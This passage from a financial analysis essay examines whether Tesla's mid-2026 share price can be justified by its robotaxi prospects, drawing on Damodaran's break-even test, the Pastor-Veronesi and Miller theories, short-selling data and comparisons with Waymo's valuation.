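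But to justify July's share price, everything except cars and energy had to be worth about $900 billion, more than twice what the example supports. A business certain to be worth $4 trillion in 2035 would be worth only $1.7 trillion today, so if dominance were the only way to make money, its chance would have to be about 53%. If the chance were 10%, the business would have to be worth $21 trillion in 2035. At 25 times earnings, that means a profit of $850 billion a year, more than the $640 billion projected for taxi and ride-hailing fares worldwide in 2032.

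So the argument from small chances suits a start-up that investors can buy cheaply, but Tesla was far too expensive for it to apply. The investor Steve Eisman, who foresaw the American housing collapse of 2008, made the same point more bluntly in September. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Eisman* that he called Tesla's multiple crazy unless you believe its robotaxis will "conquer the world", which he doesn't.

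A buyer who counts on Tesla's other products can be less optimistic about robotaxis. If FSD and humanoid robots are worth what Morgan Stanley estimated, robotaxis had to account for only $87 of July's share price, less than the $105 in the example. But the other products offer little protection if robotaxis fail, because FSD subscriptions depend on the same software.

### Damodaran's break-even test

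Damodaran's last published value for a Tesla share appears to be about $150, from March 2025. That was about 35% below the price at the time, according to The Irish Times' *Howard Lutnick is wrong about ‘unbelievable’, ‘cheap’ Tesla* (2025). Nine months later the shares closed at more than three times his estimate. In *Dissent and Debate*, Damodaran acknowledges that some readers point to his history of undervaluing Tesla, while others find him far too generous.

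In December 2025 he used a different method, calculating the revenue a company would need to justify its market value. He gave each company five years to reach that revenue and assumed that shareholders would receive 2% of the market value in cash each year. Tesla pays no dividend, so this assumption favored it. Even so, at its profit margin of 5.31%, Tesla would need more than $2.2 trillion of revenue, which means growing 86.4% a year. None of the other 11 companies he tested, the largest in the world by market value, needed growth anywhere near as fast.

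Damodaran then asks whether such a result is possible, plausible and probable. He thinks Tesla's $2.2 trillion is at the edge of possible, even with robots and automated driving. But he also gives the optimists' answer that the new businesses would have much higher margins. The $2.2 trillion implies a profit of about $117 billion, which Tesla could earn on less than $600 billion of revenue at a 20% margin.

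That is a fair answer, though it doesn't rescue the five-year timetable, since even JPMorgan forecast revenue of only about $203 billion for 2030.

### Can uncertainty make a share worth more?

Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that uncertainty about a young company's future profitability can raise its fair price because growth compounds, although people usually think of uncertainty as a reason to pay less.

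A company that has 1,000 robotaxis and doubles its fleet every year for nine years ends up with 512,000. Now suppose investors think growth of 50% a year and growth of 150% a year are equally likely, so the average growth rate is still 100%. Slow growth would produce about 38,000 cars and fast growth 3.8 million, for an average of 1.9 million. That is nearly four times as many as with steady doubling, because fast growth adds far more cars than slow growth takes away.

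Pastor and Veronesi fitted a model of this kind to Nasdaq prices near their peak. The amount of uncertainty needed to explain the prices also matched how volatile the shares were, which supports the model. Tesla's shares were volatile too, losing about a fifth of their value in one week of July. But prices also swing a lot in a bubble, so volatility can't show whether uncertainty or a bubble explains Tesla's price.

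The example depends on the fast case being possible. If rivals or a lack of passengers kept the fleet below a million cars, the average would drop to about 519,000, and uncertainty would add almost nothing. Taxis face such a limit, since each extra car in a city has fewer passengers left to carry. Investors may also want a higher return for bearing the uncertainty, especially if robotaxis would do worst in a recession, when their other investments would be falling too.

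The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. Pastor and Veronesi could still be right, because a price can be fair when there are good odds of rapid growth and still collapse when the growth fails to arrive. But Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued in 2002 that internet companies' earnings would have had to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. The disagreement is largely about how much weight a sensible investor should have given to the very best outcomes, and the disagreement about Tesla's price is largely about the same question.

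### Software spreads cheaply, but cars don't

Optimists about Tesla expect its robotaxi service to grow fast because copying the software to a car in another city costs almost nothing. Weekly driverless mileage rose fourteenfold between July and October, which shows how quickly the service can grow once Tesla trusts the software.

But most of that growth was in Austin, and every new city needs cars, depots, chargers and remote staff. At $30,000 each, 100,000 Cybercabs would cost $3 billion up front. James Picariello of BNP Paribas, who had a $280 price target and the equivalent of a sell rating on the stock, called Tesla's investment plans "exceedingly aggressive" (Tolomia, 2026, *Tesla short sellers pocketed $4 billion as the stock plunged*).

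Waymo is also expanding, despite its reliance on maps. Electrek (2026) reported that Waymo had confirmed Tokyo and London as its first foreign markets by February. By 4 November it had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, according to the private-company research firm Sacra (2026). Other carmakers may not need to develop their own driving software. In Stocktwits' *Tesla Bear Bets Hit Record Low* (2026), the fund manager Gary Black warns that Nvidia's partnerships with them could challenge Tesla's lead.

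If several companies can offer driverless rides in the same city, they will undercut one another until a fare covers little more than the cost of the ride, including a normal return on the car. A fleet is then worth roughly what it would cost to build another, which is about $96 billion for 3.2 million Cybercabs. To justify July's share price with robotaxis alone, the business has to be worth about $2.1 trillion in 2035, so over 95% of its value would have to come from something competitors can't copy.

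Waymo has operated driverless cars for years, so the ability to do that can't be Tesla's advantage. Tesla has a better chance of gaining an advantage by operating them much more cheaply, with cars from its own factories. Even then, it would need to stay cheaper for a long time, because investors buying the stock in 2035 would be paying for profits in the decades after that.

### Do optimists set the price?

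A share's market price can be far from investors' average opinion of its worth. The economist Edward Miller explained why in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Suppose ten investors think a share is worth $100, $150, $200 and so on up to $550. Each wants one share, but only three exist. The three most optimistic buy them at a price between $400 and $450, although the average opinion is $325. If the investors disagree more, the price goes up, even if the average stays the same.

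Short sellers can correct this. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less before returning them, which lets pessimists add to the supply of shares. Miller's argument therefore applies when short selling is expensive or difficult. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that the price can then rise above even the most optimistic investor's estimate of what the share will earn, because buyers hope to sell later to someone willing to pay more.

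Investors disagreed about Tesla, with some analysts' price targets in July 2026 below $300 and others well above $450. But shorting the stock was cheap. On 5 November, borrowing Tesla shares cost 0.31% a year, or $31 on a $10,000 bet, according to ORTEX's *Tesla (TSLA) Short Interest* (2026). Short sellers had sold only 2.57% of the shares available for trading, so plenty were left to borrow.

The fee may have been a little higher in July, when more people were betting against Tesla. Short positions rose from about 61 million shares in mid-March to 75 million in mid-May, according to Equibles' *Short Interest History* (2026), and to nearly 80 million just before the July results, according to 金融界's *空头大军压境+股价技术面转弱！Q2财报成特斯拉(TSLA.US)“突围”关键* (2026). The data firm S3 Partners called these positions the most crowded since 2021 relative to trading in the shares, but that was partly because trading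 had slowed. The positions were still only about 2% of Tesla's shares, and short sellers could have bought them all back in less than two days of normal trading.

Shorting Tesla was also profitable for a while. Tolomia reported that short sellers made about $4.1 billion on paper on 23 July alone, which brought their gains for the year to about $8.9 billion. Webull (2026) notes that such gains can disappear if the shares rebound, and within three months Tesla's shares had risen 36% from their July low.

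The risk of short selling supports Miller's argument better than the fee, which was small. A buyer can lose only the money invested, while a short seller's losses have no limit. A pessimist can be right about a company and still run out of money before the price falls. Damodaran once told the Wall Street Journal that Tesla's price was hard to justify but that many short sellers were "getting steam rolled", according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Aswath Damodaran discusses Tesla's stock value*. Many funds also don't short at all, so their managers can act on a low opinion of Tesla only by not owning it.

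The wider evidence for Miller is mixed. If he is right, the shares investors disagree about most should do worse later, as the excess optimism wears off. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006) found the opposite in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, using a measure of disagreement designed to exclude uncertainty about a company's earnings. Miller's theory probably suited Tesla better in its early years on the stock market. Pierson (2018) reported in *It has never been easier to short Tesla, any takers?* that the cost of borrowing Tesla's shares fell to the ordinary level in November 2018, for the first time in over five years. Optimism may well have inflated the price in 2026, but not because short selling was expensive.

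### When every company is supposed to win

Investors can also overprice a whole industry without obviously overpricing any one company in it. Cornell and Damodaran (2020) call this *The Big Market Delusion*. A large new market attracts founders and investors who are overconfident about their own chances. Suppose five companies each persuade their backers that they will win 40% of it. Any one of the five could be right, but their forecasts add up to 200% of the market. Prices fall once that becomes clear. The paper's examples are the internet retailers of the 1990s, online advertising and cannabis.

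Tesla and Waymo could both collect enough fares to justify their valuations without taking the whole projected taxi and ride-hailing market. At $2.00 a mile, Tesla would need about $236 billion of fares in 2035 to justify July's share price. If Waymo's investors, who valued it at $126 billion in February, also want a 10% annual return and a value of 25 times earnings, and Waymo earns the same margin as Tesla, it would need about $33 billion. Together they would need roughly $270 billion, or 42% of the market projected for 2032, which leaves room for Zoox and the Chinese companies.

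Both valuations assume that the company keeps 36 cents of every dollar in fares after tax, a margin that two strong competitors in the same cities could hardly maintain for long. Investors in robotaxis are more likely to be overestimating the profit per ride than the number of rides.

An overpriced industry can still include companies that are not overpriced. Discussing AI companies, Damodaran allows that one or two may win a market even when investors have paid too much for the group. Tesla's shareholders can therefore accept that the industry is overpriced and still think Tesla will win. But Tesla's valuation is by far the largest in the industry, so if the group as a whole is overpriced, Tesla probably accounts for most of the excess.

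### What investors paid for Waymo

Waymo raised $16 billion on 2 February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, which includes the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). The company was therefore valued at $110 billion before the investment, the figure Ludlow and Kirchfeld had reported in *Waymo seeking about $16 billion near $110 billion valuation* (2026). Coverager's *Waymo raises $16 billion* reports that Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week.

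Waymo's investors, like Tesla's shareholders, think driverless taxis will be worth a great deal, and they also valued the company far ahead of what it had deployed. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year that month, so investors paid about 355 times sales for a company that was losing money.

No sale has set a separate price for Tesla's robotaxi business, so the table uses Morgan Stanley's October estimate of $123 a share, or $435 billion at the diluted share count. The figures for Tesla's cars and rides are the rough estimates based on its mileage, except for July's count of 30 cars.

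| Business | Value | Driverless cars | Rides a week | Value per car | Value per weekly ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | $126 billion | about 3,000 (June) | 400,000 | $42 million | $315,000 |
| Tesla, July 2026 | $435 billion | about 30 | 5,000 | $14.5 billion | $87 million |
| Tesla, October 2026 | $435 billion | about 430 | 70,000 | $1 billion | $6.2 million |

Per car, the estimate for Tesla was about 345 times Waymo's valuation in July and 24 times in October. Per weekly ride, the ratio fell from about 276 to 20. Tesla's figures would roughly double if they were based on the $900 billion that everything except cars and energy had to be worth to justify July's share price.

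These ratios are weak evidence about whether the price is fair, even though they look absurd. A company about to deploy its first thousand cars has an enormous value per car, or an infinite one if it has no cars yet. Most of the difference between July and October comes from dividing the same $435 billion by a bigger fleet.

Waymo's valuation isn't a perfect yardstick either. Alphabet, which already owned most of Waymo, reportedly supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion, so outside investors put in only about $3 billion. Their shares may have come with protections that ordinary shareholders don't get, as is common in private funding rounds, and that would make the $126 billion somewhat too high. The valuation also predates Waymo's growth by the summer, when it was providing at least 100,000 more rides a week. And anyone who thought investors had overpaid couldn't sell Waymo short.

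Morgan Stanley values Tesla's robotaxi business at about three and a half times Waymo's February valuation. Yet in the spring, Waymo was driving seven times as far each week as Tesla did in its best week of October. For both valuations to be right, Tesla has to overtake Waymo by a wide margin or earn much more from each ride. Tesla's ability to build its own cars cheaply is a reason to think it might. If it does neither, then Tesla's robotaxi business is worth less than the bank thinks or Waymo was undervalued in February.
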